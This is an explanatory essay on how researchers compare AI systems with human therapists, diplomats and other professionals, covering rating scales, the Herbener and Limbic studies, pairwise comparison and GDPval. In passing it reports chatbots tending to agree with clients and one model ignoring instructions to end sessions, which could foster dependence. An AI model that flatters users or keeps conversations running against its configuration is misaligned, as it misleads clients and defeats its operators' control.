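# Comparing AI with human experts in therapy, diplomacy and other work that has no objective score

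## Why therapy and diplomacy have no objective score

Researchers compare AI systems with human practitioners to find out whether the systems do the job equally well. In some fields this is fairly simple, because a person or a program can mark the answer. A chess engine checks a move by searching the positions that could follow from it, and the rules determine who has won. A mathematician can check a proof line by line. When an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results in summer 2026, they came with proofs that others could check, as Taylor (2026) pointed out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

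Nobody can objectively score an hour of psychotherapy or the text of a ceasefire agreement. A reader can tell whether the therapist listened or whether two clauses contradict each other. But the therapist's job is to help the client recover and the diplomat's is to end the fighting, and neither result can be seen in the transcript or the agreement.

AI has advanced fastest on work that a machine can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue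 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In both cases, the evidence that AI lags is expert opinion. That opinion may well be sound, but anyone who wants to know how wide the gap is must first decide how far to trust it.

### Three obstacles

The results of therapy and diplomacy come late. A client who feels well at the last session may relapse months later, and the therapist will seldom hear of it. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* that formal assessments are quite rare, both at the end of treatment and six months to a year afterwards. Diplomats face a longer wait, since two governments may stop fighting within days of signing a ceasefire, but it can take ten years to learn whether the truce led to a settlement or only gave both armies time to rearm.

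Results also have many causes. A client whose depression lifts during treatment may have found work or made up with a sister in the same months. Tracey and colleagues attribute much of the outcome of therapy to the severity of the client's problem and to the client's motivation, support and money. Experienced therapists often take on harder cases, so the better of two therapists can easily have worse average results. Similarly, a truce may hold because it was well drafted or because one side had run out of shells, and nobody can rerun the war without the agreement to find out which.

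People may disagree about whether a result was good even when they know what happened and what caused it. Suppose a client decides during therapy to leave a marriage. The client is glad but the spouse is not, and the client's scores on a symptom questionnaire may worsen for some months. Therapists of different schools also have different aims. Hill, Spiegel and colleagues (2017), in *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, contrast behavioural therapists, who try to help a client overcome a specific problem such as social anxiety, with psychodynamic therapists, who try to help a client gain insight into unconscious conflict. In diplomacy, a ceasefire that freezes a front line saves lives but leaves an invader holding the land. A family living beside the line and a refugee whose house is on the occupied side could agree on every fact and still judge the agreement differently.

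These obstacles call for different remedies. Researchers can wait for late outcomes if someone funds the wait. In therapy, they can separate a treatment's effects from other causes by assigning many clients to treatments at random, so that events such as getting a new job or reconciling with a sister even out between the groups. They can't do this in diplomacy because there aren't enough similar wars to assign. More data won't settle a disagreement about goals, so researchers have to choose whose view counts or report several views.

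### Criterion, reliability and validity

Because researchers can't measure the result itself, they measure a substitute, such as a rater's opinion of a transcript or a client's answers to a questionnaire. Psychologists call the result that these measures are meant to track, such as a client's recovery or a lasting peace, the *criterion*. *Reliability* is how consistent a measure is across raters and occasions. *Validity* is how well it measures what its users claim it measures.

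A measure can be reliable without being valid. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives an example with an LLM judge, a large language model that stands in for a human rater. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions for GPT-4, a leading model of the time, and raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%. They acknowledged that this did not make its verdicts accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

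Unreliability reduces validity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 experiment in which L. R. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose people as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tested both the clinician and the model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, and their advantage was that they treated the same scores the same way every time.

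Experiments like this need a recorded outcome to score judgments against, and where one exists, comparing people with machines is an old and fairly routine practice. Grove and colleagues (2000), whose review Kahneman and Klein summarise, collected 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical rules, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, the people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The outcomes included suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays, all of which are eventually recorded. Researchers can therefore score a therapist's forecasts about a client, but this doesn't bring them closer to scoring the therapy itself.

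### What "expert-level" can mean

Claims that an AI system performs "at expert level" conflate at least three standards. The system might meet the minimum that a profession requires of its members, match the average practitioner, or match the best.

In an invented example, raters score ten therapists from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. The therapists get 42, 48, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70, 78 and 92, an average of 63. An AI system gets 64, so it passes and scores one point above the average but 28 points below the best therapist. If the researchers had recruited only therapists who pass, the two lowest scores would disappear and the average would rise to 67.5, above the AI system's score.

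| Standard | Score needed, all ten therapists | AI with 64 | Score needed, the eight who pass | AI with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum competence | 50 | meets it | 50 | meets it |
| Average practitioner | 63 | meets it | 67.5 | falls short |
| Best practitioner | 92 | falls short | 92 | falls short |

The AI is the same in both halves of the table. A reader told only that it "matched human therapists" needs to know which therapists, and how the researchers found them.

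A minimum standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 22 of 29 practising therapists reached the competence threshold on a revised version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Observers use this scale to rate skill in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. An AI that only just reached the threshold would have outscored the other seven therapists. It would not necessarily be an expert, though. Hill and colleagues observe that trainees are often competent by the end of a doctorate but still have a good deal of growing to do.

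It is hard to decide where to draw the line for the top standard. Hill and colleagues treat expertise as a continuum and accept that any cut-off, such as the top 10%, is arbitrary. Goodyear, Wampold and colleagues (2017), in *Psychotherapy Expertise Should Mean Superior Outcomes and Demonstrable Improvement Over Time*, object that with a top-10% cut-off, ten therapists in every hundred would be experts even if none of them helped anybody. If the scores are also noisy, the highest-scoring therapist in a sample was probably lucky as well as skilled, and would probably score lower on a second try. An AI's failure to match that score may therefore be due to the therapist's luck.

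### When experience produces skill

Years in practice can mislead researchers looking for the best practitioners to compare with an AI, and Kahneman and Klein explain why. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of confident professionals, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick judgments turned out well. They agreed that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that signs available now predict what happens later, and the practitioner needs prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

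Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they learn to spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. The infection produces signs they can notice, and the test soon confirms or refutes their hunch. People can learn even when chance affects the results, as poker players do when they lose many good bets but still find out which bets are good. Stock traders have a harder time learning because any public sign of a share's future value is already reflected in its price.

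Therapists and diplomats get only some of the feedback they need. Kahneman and Klein write that psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may have ample feedback on short-term tasks, but that their feedback on failed long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A therapist can see at once that a question made the client withdraw, and a diplomat may know by evening whether the other delegation will accept a clause. But the diplomat can't know that soon whether the clause will keep the peace, and experts have a bad record on such questions. In Tetlock's research, which Kahneman and Klein cite, experienced experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. This is not quite a finding about diplomats, since a poor forecaster might be a good negotiator, but it suggests that diplomats learn little from long service about which agreements last.

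Practitioners may not notice that they lack feedback. Goodyear and colleagues cite a sample of therapists who estimated that 91% of their clients had good outcomes, when the true figure was 40%. They identified only one in 40 of the clients who left treatment worse off than when they started.

Whether psychotherapy meets the two conditions at all has been contentious within the profession. In 1992, James Shanteau reviewed occupations by whether their experienced members performed well, and placed clinical psychologists and psychiatrists among the poor performers, along with stockbrokers and court judges. In *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014) examined the claim that psychotherapy is a profession without expertise and found it reasonable. They argued that therapists as a group do not improve with time in practice, and attributed this to the shortage of good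 information about how clients fare. They did not deny that therapy helps people, or that some therapists are very good.

The paper drew several replies, which Tracey and colleagues answered the following year. Hendlin took offence on behalf of expert therapists and called for better research. Tracey and colleagues answered that such therapists may exist, but that their argument was about the profession as a whole. Oddli, Halvorsen and Rønnestad said that experienced clinicians think about cases differently from beginners. That may be true, but nobody had linked the difference to better results for clients. McMahan objected that the paper ignored supervision, and Tracey and colleagues replied that most supervision happens in training, before the years of practice in question.

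Shanteau and Weiss distinguished *coherence*, agreement with the theory and accepted practice of a field, from *correspondence*, agreement with some external reality. They conceded that therapists show expertise in the first sense and suggested that this may be the right sense for therapy. But they also gave an example that weakens the suggestion, an astrologer who follows the standards of astrology perfectly and predicts nothing. Tracey and colleagues insisted on correspondence, with client outcomes as the external reality. The choice matters a great deal for a comparison with AI, because a system that has learned from therapists' writings could become very coherent without doing clients any good.

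Hill and colleagues replied in 2017 that a therapist could improve with experience, as Shanteau's definition of expertise requires, and still be mediocre. They also noted that much of the 2014 evidence concerned the accuracy of clinical judgments, which is a different skill from conducting therapy. They proposed eight criteria instead of one, including performance, client outcomes, reputation and the therapist's self-assessment. Goodyear and colleagues answered with a parable about a planet whose inhabitants play a solitary game, rarely watch one another play, keep score however they like, and mostly rate themselves well above average. They argued that with eight criteria, nearly everyone who stays in the field long enough can claim to be an expert.

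The complaint about clinical judgment was fair against the 2014 paper, but it is weaker now because later researchers followed client outcomes directly. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues tracked 170 therapists and 6,591 clients at the counselling centre of a large American university. Clients filled in a questionnaire on their distress and functioning before each session, and the researchers compared each client's first and last scores. As therapists gained experience, their clients improved very slightly less, although some therapists did get better and fewer clients left after one or two sessions. The therapists could see the scores throughout, which suggests that feedback is not enough if nobody has to act on it. However, half of the therapists were in the data for less than about two and a half years, so the study is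 weaker evidence about whole careers than its size might suggest.

Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does Practice Really Make Perfect?*, studied 241 therapists and 3,432 clients at a German clinic and largely found no link between therapists' experience and their clients' outcomes. They did find preliminary signs that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to get the same results.

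One recent study offers some evidence to the contrary. Zumbul and Kivlighan (2026), whose study the psychologist Chow describes, followed 45 trainees whose supervisors reviewed recordings of their sessions. More hours of supervised experience were associated with less distress among clients, a small to moderate difference of 0.31 standard deviations. If general skill were building up, the benefit of those hours should have been greater for clients whom a trainee saw later, but it was not. The study had no control group, and Chow suspects that the result reflects a rich training environment more than experience. That reading fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well, since close review of recordings provides feedback that ordinary practice lacks.

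A study that compares an AI with therapists who have fifteen years of experience therefore has not yet tested it against the best therapists. To identify the best, the researchers would need to know how each therapist's clients fared, adjusted for how ill they were at the start, and therapists seldom have this data even for their own clients.

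## Scoring whole sessions with expert raters

When researchers have no record of how clients fared, they can ask an expert to listen to a recording of the session or read a transcript and score what the therapist did. Experts usually score CBT sessions with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), also called the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which Jeffrey Young wrote in 1980 with Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy.

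### How the scale works

The scoring form, the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), has 11 items. The rater scores each from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), so totals run from 0 to 66. Six items cover general therapeutic skills and five cover skills specific to CBT. The last column below gives averages from *The Factor Structure of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale* (Affrunti and Creed, 2019), which analysed 1,298 sessions by 355 therapists at community clinics. All the therapists had already taken a course in CBT.

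| Item | What earns a high score | Community average |
|---|---|---|
| *General skills* | | |
| Agenda | Agreeing on specific problems for the session, ranking them and sticking to them | 2.18 |
| Feedback | Checking that the client follows, and asking for reactions | 2.14 |
| Understanding | Grasping what the client implies as well as what the client says | 3.10 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Warmth, confidence, genuineness, professionalism | 3.83 |
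| Collaboration | Working as a team on a problem that both think important | 3.14 |
| Pacing | Using the time well, at a speed that suits the client | 2.76 |
| *CBT skills* | | |
| Guided discovery | Asking questions that let clients reach their own conclusions | 2.54 |
| Key cognitions or behaviours | Finding the thoughts or habits at the centre of the problem | 2.59 |
| Strategy for change | A coherent and promising plan | 2.39 |
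| Application of techniques | Carrying out the plan skilfully | 2.07 |
| Homework | Reviewing the last assignment and setting a fitting new one | 1.83 |

Researchers usually count a total of at least 40 as competent, a convention from clinical trials of CBT. That averages about 3.6 per item, between "satisfactory" and "good". A therapist who sets no homework can still pass by scoring 4 on every other item. Nobody can pass on general skills alone, because those six items add up to 36 at most.

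The form describes what a therapist does at levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, and raters use the odd numbers for cases in between. Young and Beck (1980), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, give raters two instructions that matter for any comparison with AI. They warn of a halo effect, in which a rater who thinks well of a therapist marks every item up. They also tell raters to disregard whether the client changed. A therapist can earn full marks with a client who gets no better, because the scale measures only skill.

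Suppose a rater is scoring a session in which a client says that her manager wants to see her on Friday and that she is going to be sacked. The therapist asks what their earlier meetings were about, and the client says holiday dates and, once, a mistake on an invoice. The therapist asks what happened after the mistake, and the client says the manager showed her how to correct it. The therapist then asks what else Friday's meeting might be about. The client says, "I suppose it could be the holidays." The therapist calls this a more balanced thought and moves on.

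On guided discovery, the therapist scores a 4 for mostly helping the client see things differently by examining evidence and alternatives, without debating. For a 6, the therapist would have had to do more to help the client draw her own conclusion, rather than supplying it. If the therapist had replied that the client's reviews were excellent and she was surely exaggerating, the score would fall to 2 or below. Young and Beck compare that style to a high-pressure salesman's, and raters should mark it down even when the reassurance is correct.

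Understanding is harder to score. A 4 requires the therapist to pick up what the client conveys indirectly, while a therapist who scores a 2 can repeat the client's words but keeps missing what she implies. "I suppose" could mean that the client has seen another possibility, or that she has given up arguing. If her voice was flat, the therapist missed something and the rater leans towards a 2, but if she sounded relieved, the same words support a 4. A real rater would also listen to the rest of the hour before deciding, because a 2 requires the therapist to miss such hints repeatedly.

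Raters need training to make judgments like these. Affrunti and Creed's 24 raters, all psychologists or postdoctoral fellows, studied the manual and then practised on archived recordings until they had scored five in a row accurately. To count as accurate, a rater had to be within one point of a reference score on every item and correctly judge whether the therapist passed. After training, the raters met regularly to compare scores they had first given independently. Trained raters can agree fairly well about who passes. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, raters agreed on this for 93% of 15 sessions, though they agreed less closely on the exact totals.

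The form's two sets of skills are not clearly separate in practice. In Affrunti and Creed's data, the two sub-totals had a correlation of 0.82, so therapists who scored well on one set usually scored well on the other. Good therapists may be good at most things, or the halo effect may have persisted despite the raters' training.

### A chatbot measured against earlier studies

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) used the scale to rate a chatbot in full sessions with real people. Earlier researchers had mostly shown judges single replies to fictional problems (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). The participants were 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. Each had one 30-minute CBT session, typing to a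 language model that ran on the researchers' own equipment. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and guided the first through getting acquainted, analysing the problem, trying a technique and closing.

Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. For a human benchmark, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies in which raters had scored therapists on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3, and the chatbot averaged 38.1 after statistical adjustment. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

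The shortfall depends heavily on which human studies go into the benchmark. Against the six that Herbener and colleagues judged to be of high quality, the chatbot was only 0.08 standard deviations behind, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Against five of medium quality, it was 0.52 ahead. The overall comparison covered 17 studies. For the average to be negative, the therapists in the remaining six, presumably the weakest studies, must have outscored the chatbot by a wide margin. The less careful studies may well have had more generous raters too. If so, the result against the high-quality studies is the better guide.

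Other benchmarks would have made the chatbot look much better. Affrunti and Creed's community therapists averaged 28.6, almost ten points below it. Those therapists were enrolled in a training programme. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* reports that 2% of the programme's therapists were competent before training and 79.6% were by the end, when the average score was 41.2. That 79.6% can't be compared directly with the chatbot's 46% to judge which is more dependable, because the programme counted therapists and Herbener and colleagues counted sessions. A therapist needed only one passing recording by the end of training, and could choose which session to submit. If the chatbot's sessions were independent tries with a 46% pass rate, it would pass at least once in three tries about 84% of the time.

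The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, such as conveying empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse on CBT skills. It was unreliable at identifying key beliefs, leading participants to their own discoveries and fitting the technique to the person. Community therapists also score higher on warmth than on technique, as the table shows, but the chatbot's gap was larger. The larger gap is some evidence that the raters were not just marking everything up or down together.

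The raters knew they were scoring an AI, which could have lowered the scores if they distrusted chatbots or raised them if they were impressed that a machine could do the task at all. Herbener stressed to Dolan that the comparison with therapists was indirect. The people treated in the earlier studies may have had more severe problems, and other research groups may apply the scale's descriptions more strictly or more leniently. The difference was only 2.2 points out of 66, so variation in strictness could account for all of it.

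### The Limbic experiment

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) compared humans and AI directly in the same experiment. The researchers are from Limbic, a company that sells AI systems for mental health care. They randomly assigned 227 participants to live, unscripted sessions with an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with Limbic's added software for clinical reasoning (the "Limbic Layer"), or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing which kind of agent had led the session.

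The models with the Limbic Layer outscored both the plain models and the therapists on every dimension of competence the clinicians assessed, including empathy. The benefit was similar for all four underlying models. This result is more favorable to AI than the one Herbener and colleagues found, and the study had a stronger design, with random assignment and blinding to keep raters' opinions of machines from affecting their scores.

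It is harder to tell how large the advantage over therapists was. Limbic reports that its agents scored 43% higher on the CTRS and that clinicians preferred them 83% of the time, but both comparisons are with plain models. A percentage gain also doesn't show whether the agents passed. A 43% gain would raise an average score from 28 to 40, or from 35 to 50.

The most prominent figure that does involve therapists has changed as others repeated it. Rollwage and colleagues report in their summary that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions on "clinician wellbeing ratings", which is not the name of the CTRS. Limbic's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, repeats the number without naming the measure. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) changes the claim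 to say that the AI beat 74% of top human sessions, which is a percentage of human sessions rather than AI sessions.

The number of therapists matters more than any of these percentages. Intelligibberish, an unsigned news site and a weak source, reports that there were six. If that is right, and a third of the participants saw a human, each therapist would have held about a dozen sessions. The top tenth of human sessions would then be seven or eight conversations, possibly all with the same one or two therapists. More participants would give a better estimate of how well those six therapists work, but would not show how six others would have done. The community averages above suggest that therapists vary a great deal.

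The clinicians who scored the sessions were blind to the treatment, so Limbic's commercial interest does not discredit their scores. That interest matters more for choices that blinding doesn't protect, such as how to recruit the human therapists, which medium to use and which figures to put in the headline. Repeating the experiment independently with thirty therapists would settle more than further analysis of the same transcripts.

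### When clients and experts disagree

The participants in Limbic's experiment also rated the sessions, and their ratings of the AI and the human therapists were statistically indistinguishable. The clinicians thus saw an advantage that the participants did not report. The clinicians may have noticed good technique that makes little difference to how a single session feels. Participants may also give high marks to anyone attentive, which would leave little room for a difference to appear. Or the experiment could have missed a real difference, especially because it included few therapists.

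*Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* (Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer, 2026), a much smaller study, found a disagreement in the opposite direction. It tested systemic therapy, in which the therapist treats a problem as part of a pattern between people. The researchers spent about two and a half months configuring a version of ChatGPT with textbooks, ethical codes, transcripts and detailed instructions. A 24-year-old graduate student then chatted with it by text for an hour about communication problems with her partner. Twelve supervisors of couple and family therapists, who averaged 18.5 years of clinical experience, read the transcript without being told that the therapist was an AI.

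The supervisors rated the session as moderate, with an average of 3.91 on a six-point scale of systemic skills. Ten of the twelve guessed that the therapist had at most 500 hours of experience with clients, and one recognised that it was an AI. They liked its questions about relationships, but all of them were concerned about its pacing and said it left the client too little room to explore. The client gave it 5 out of 5 for satisfaction. Her main suggestion, nearly the opposite of the supervisors' advice, was that its answers could be longer.

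One client and one session can't establish how good the system is. The study also had no human transcript for comparison, which particularly weakens the "novice" verdict, since the supervisors might also have underestimated an experienced therapist from eight pages of text alone. Still, the study clearly shows trained raters noticing something that the client did not mind. Clients may approve of a session partly because chatbots tend to agree with people, and experts may criticise it partly because they prefer their own school of therapy. Several of these supervisors did criticise the session from the standpoint of their own approach.

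### Why the two CBT studies differ

Herbener and colleagues' chatbot scored slightly below therapists, and Limbic's scored above them. Differences between the two systems probably explain much of this gap. In Limbic's own comparison, the same models did far worse without the software built around them. Herbener and colleagues also gave their chatbot some help, but it mainly guided the model through the phases of a session. That does not address the trouble they found in adapting techniques to the individual.

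The human benchmarks differed as well. Limbic's therapists worked in text, according to The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery*. This made blinding possible and gave the raters the same kind of material from everyone. But the therapists couldn't use their voices or faces, and they had to type against a system that can produce a well-formed paragraph in seconds. A therapist who types slowly gets through less in the same time, and may skip the summary or the homework. Therapists in the older studies in Herbener and colleagues' benchmark didn't have this handicap if those studies used recordings of spoken sessions, as the scale's designers mainly intended. On this account, Limbic's advantage would shrink if its therapists could talk. Measuring by how much would require an experiment with both spoken and typed human sessions.

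The raters in Herbener and colleagues' study were students who knew they were scoring an AI, while Limbic's were blinded clinicians. It would be fairly easy to test whether these differences affected the scores. Limbic's clinicians could score a sample of Herbener and colleagues' transcripts, mixed with human ones, and their totals could be compared directly with the students'.

### What a transcript leaves out

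The CTRS form allows raters to score a session from videotape, audiotape, a transcript or live observation. But several of its descriptions depend on hearing or seeing the session. A 6 for understanding requires appropriate verbal and non-verbal responses, and its description mentions tone of voice. A 6 for feedback requires skill in responding to non-verbal reactions. Young and Beck also list eye contact as one way a therapist conveys warmth. A rater with only a transcript has to leave these cues out or guess at them.

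Automated scoring hints at which items are hardest to rate from words alone. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*, which predicts CTRS scores from the words of a session, describes understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration as especially difficult to model from language. Human readers can infer more than the software could, but the chatbot in Herbener and colleagues' study did well on much the same qualities, so its best scores may be the ones with the weakest evidence.

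When a session took place entirely in writing, the transcript leaves out less, because the client had no tone of voice to go on either. If the client with the Friday meeting types "I suppose it could be the holidays", her therapist knows no more about her mood than the rater does, so the rater can fairly judge how the therapist handled the words. But a therapist in the room might have seen her look away, and a comparison held entirely in text doesn't measure that ability.

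Transcripts also leave out timing. Erdem and colleagues deleted the model's processing time from theirs to keep the supervisors blind, and written text does not show silences anyway. The supervisors could still judge some aspects of pace. They noticed that the therapist followed an interpretation immediately with another question, offered the client a short list of emotions to choose from, and used more words than the client did. But one supervisor found it hard to assess skill from a transcript and struggled to tell whether the session was spontaneous or fictional.

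### One session in place of a treatment

CBT normally runs for many sessions, and parts of the CTRS depend on this. To earn a 4 or a 6 for homework, a therapist must review the previous assignment, and in a first session there isn't one. A strict rater would therefore give a first session no more than 3 for homework, however good the new assignment. Raters may instead ignore a description that does not apply and use the general scale from "poor" to "excellent", but two raters may do this differently. The missing assignment affects everyone equally in Limbic's experiment, where each participant had a single session. In Herbener and colleagues' comparison, it probably lowered only the chatbot's score, because the earlier studies could record therapists in the middle of a treatment. Losing two or three points on homework would be enough to explain the whole gap.

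A larger omission favours the chatbot. Young and Beck believed that a therapist's *conceptualization*, the working explanation of why this client has this problem, is among the most important influences on long-term success. They also admitted that raters can hardly judge it from one session. Raters infer it from whether the therapist's questions and assignments seem coherent. A system could seem coherent for half an hour and still fail to notice in week six that its explanation was wrong.

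*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a five-level classification of AI systems for therapy. A level-two system can manage a single session and apply standard techniques fluently, but can't plan across sessions or monitor progress. A level-three system stays consistent for weeks, and a level-four system for the months of a full treatment. Single-session experiments test only for level two, so a score of 60 out of 66 in one would not be evidence that the system is capable of the higher levels.

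Because each student met the chatbot only once, it is also hard to interpret the variation that surprised Herbener. The 35 sessions that scored below 40 may mean that the chatbot occasionally does poorly with anyone, in which case a client in a longer treatment would get a mixture of good and bad sessions. Or the chatbot may do poorly with certain people every time, which would be worse because those clients would get bad treatment throughout. A second session with the same 65 students would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

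Erdem and colleagues found another problem that a session score can hide. They tried and failed to make their model end the conversation after 50 minutes, and it continued for as long as the user wanted. A rater who reads a transcript with a tidy ending has no reason to suspect this. Over months of treatment, an AI therapist that never ends a session could encourage a client to depend on it.

### Points for visible structure

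Raters using the CTRS look for many behaviours that are easy to see and easy to put in an instruction, such as agreeing on an agenda, asking for feedback, summarising and setting homework. A developer can have a model do all of these in every session. Good CBT therapists do them too, so it is reasonable to build them in, but a system might perform the steps without the judgment that makes them useful.

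The original scale offers some protection because its higher levels describe quality. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* gives examples of therapists using the word "agenda" in sessions that scored low and high on the scale's agenda item. The low scorer asks what the agenda is for today. The high scorer suggests adding something the client has just raised and checks that the client wants to discuss it. A rater who follows the scale's descriptions will score the two differently, but a hurried one might just note that there was an agenda.

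A newer version of the scale relies more on counting. *CTRS R and CBT Checklist* (Miller, 2022) lists five behaviours for the agenda item. A therapist scores 0 for completing none of them, 1 for some and 2 for all five. The top score of 3 also requires the therapist to deal with everything important to the client and to follow the agenda unless the two openly discuss a change. Such checklists should help raters agree, because it is easier to see whether a therapist did something than how well. They also give developers a more exact list of behaviours to build to.

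Some developers already train models on the scale. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a training method in which an LLM judge scores practice conversations on CTRS items, and the model learns to produce conversations that earn a higher combined score for skill and safety. It also reports that eight language models without this training did poorly on two structural parts of a session, agenda and homework, in short conversations with a simulated client. The conversations had only five turns on each side, which left little room for either. But the result fits Herbener and colleagues' finding that their chatbot was better at warmth than technique, and it helps to explain how added software could raise Limbic's scores so much.

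A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of overall skill for a model that developers have trained or instructed to produce the skills on the scale than it is for a human therapist. A therapist who sets good agendas has usually learned the rest of the craft in the same training and practice, so raters can take the visible skills as a sign of others they can't see. Researchers could test whether the same inference holds for a model by having the raters also score something the developers had not prepared for, such as how the model responds when a client returns in the fourth week and says the homework made things worse.

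## Blind comparison of AI and human work

A rater may be unsure whether a therapist deserves a 3 or a 4 for guided discovery, yet have no doubt which of two therapists did it better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at scoring one. Researchers use this ability in a *pairwise comparison*, in which a rater picks the better of two pieces of work. The comparison is blind when the rater doesn't know which piece came from an AI system and which came from a practitioner.

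### From single choices to a scale

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know whether an AI system can write briefing notes. Researchers give the system and a desk officer the same documents and the same request, such as a two-page note for a minister about to discuss fishing quotas. They remove the names, put both notes in the same template and toss a coin to decide which one the rater reads first, because some raters favour whatever comes first. The rater, an experienced diplomat, reads both notes and picks the better one or declares a tie. The researchers then check which note was the AI's and record a win, tie or loss for it. They repeat this with other requests, officers and raters, since a single result might only reflect an unusually poor note from one officer.

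If the AI has 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses after 100 comparisons, the researchers can report its success rate as 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on whether they count a tie as a loss, half a win or a win.

| Treatment of ties | AI's rate | Desk officers' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | 30% | 50% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 40% | 60% |
| Count a tie as a win | 50% | 70% |

With 30% AI wins, 20% ties and 50% professional wins, someone writing a press release could truthfully say that the AI matched or beat professionals half the time, even though the professionals matched or beat the AI 70% of the time. These two rates add up to more than 100% because both include the ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side makes the rates always add up to 100%, but it hides how many ties there were.

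To place several competitors on one scale, researchers often use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives competitors A and B the strengths *a* and *b*, and the chance that A wins depends only on the difference between them:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here e is the constant 2.718. If A's win rate is *p*, the difference in strength is *a* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Equal competitors have a difference of 0. A win rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference is ln 1.5, or 0.41. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 and a difference of 1.10. The same change in win rate changes the difference more when the win rate is near 0% or 100%, so going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, while going from 50% to 75% adds only 1.10.

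Because differences add up, the model can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A is 1.50 above C and should beat it about 82% of the time. The prediction fails if raters value different things in different pairs. They might prefer A to B because A is thorough and B to C because B is tactful, but prefer C to A because C is short.

The scale also has no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the strengths can't show whether the briefing notes in a set are all excellent or all terrible.

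### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparison to test AI models on work from 44 occupations. The OpenAI researchers chose mainly digital jobs in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable that the professional produced in response. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

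Human graders compared deliverables on 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. A grader from the occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. That total overstates the evidence because all nine comparisons on a task used the same human deliverable, so one professional's poor work could give the model nine wins. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

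Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, with graders judging 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human's or better. Across the models, the most common reason graders preferred the human deliverable was that the AI had not fully followed the instructions.

Win rates also varied with the file format. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where graders liked its layout. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that format may not be the whole explanation, because the text tasks tend to come from different occupations. They also found black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When they told it to check its work more rigorously, partly by viewing the pages as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, but the model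 surely had not learned anything new about the 44 occupations. Graders' overall preferences combine substance and appearance, so the win rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

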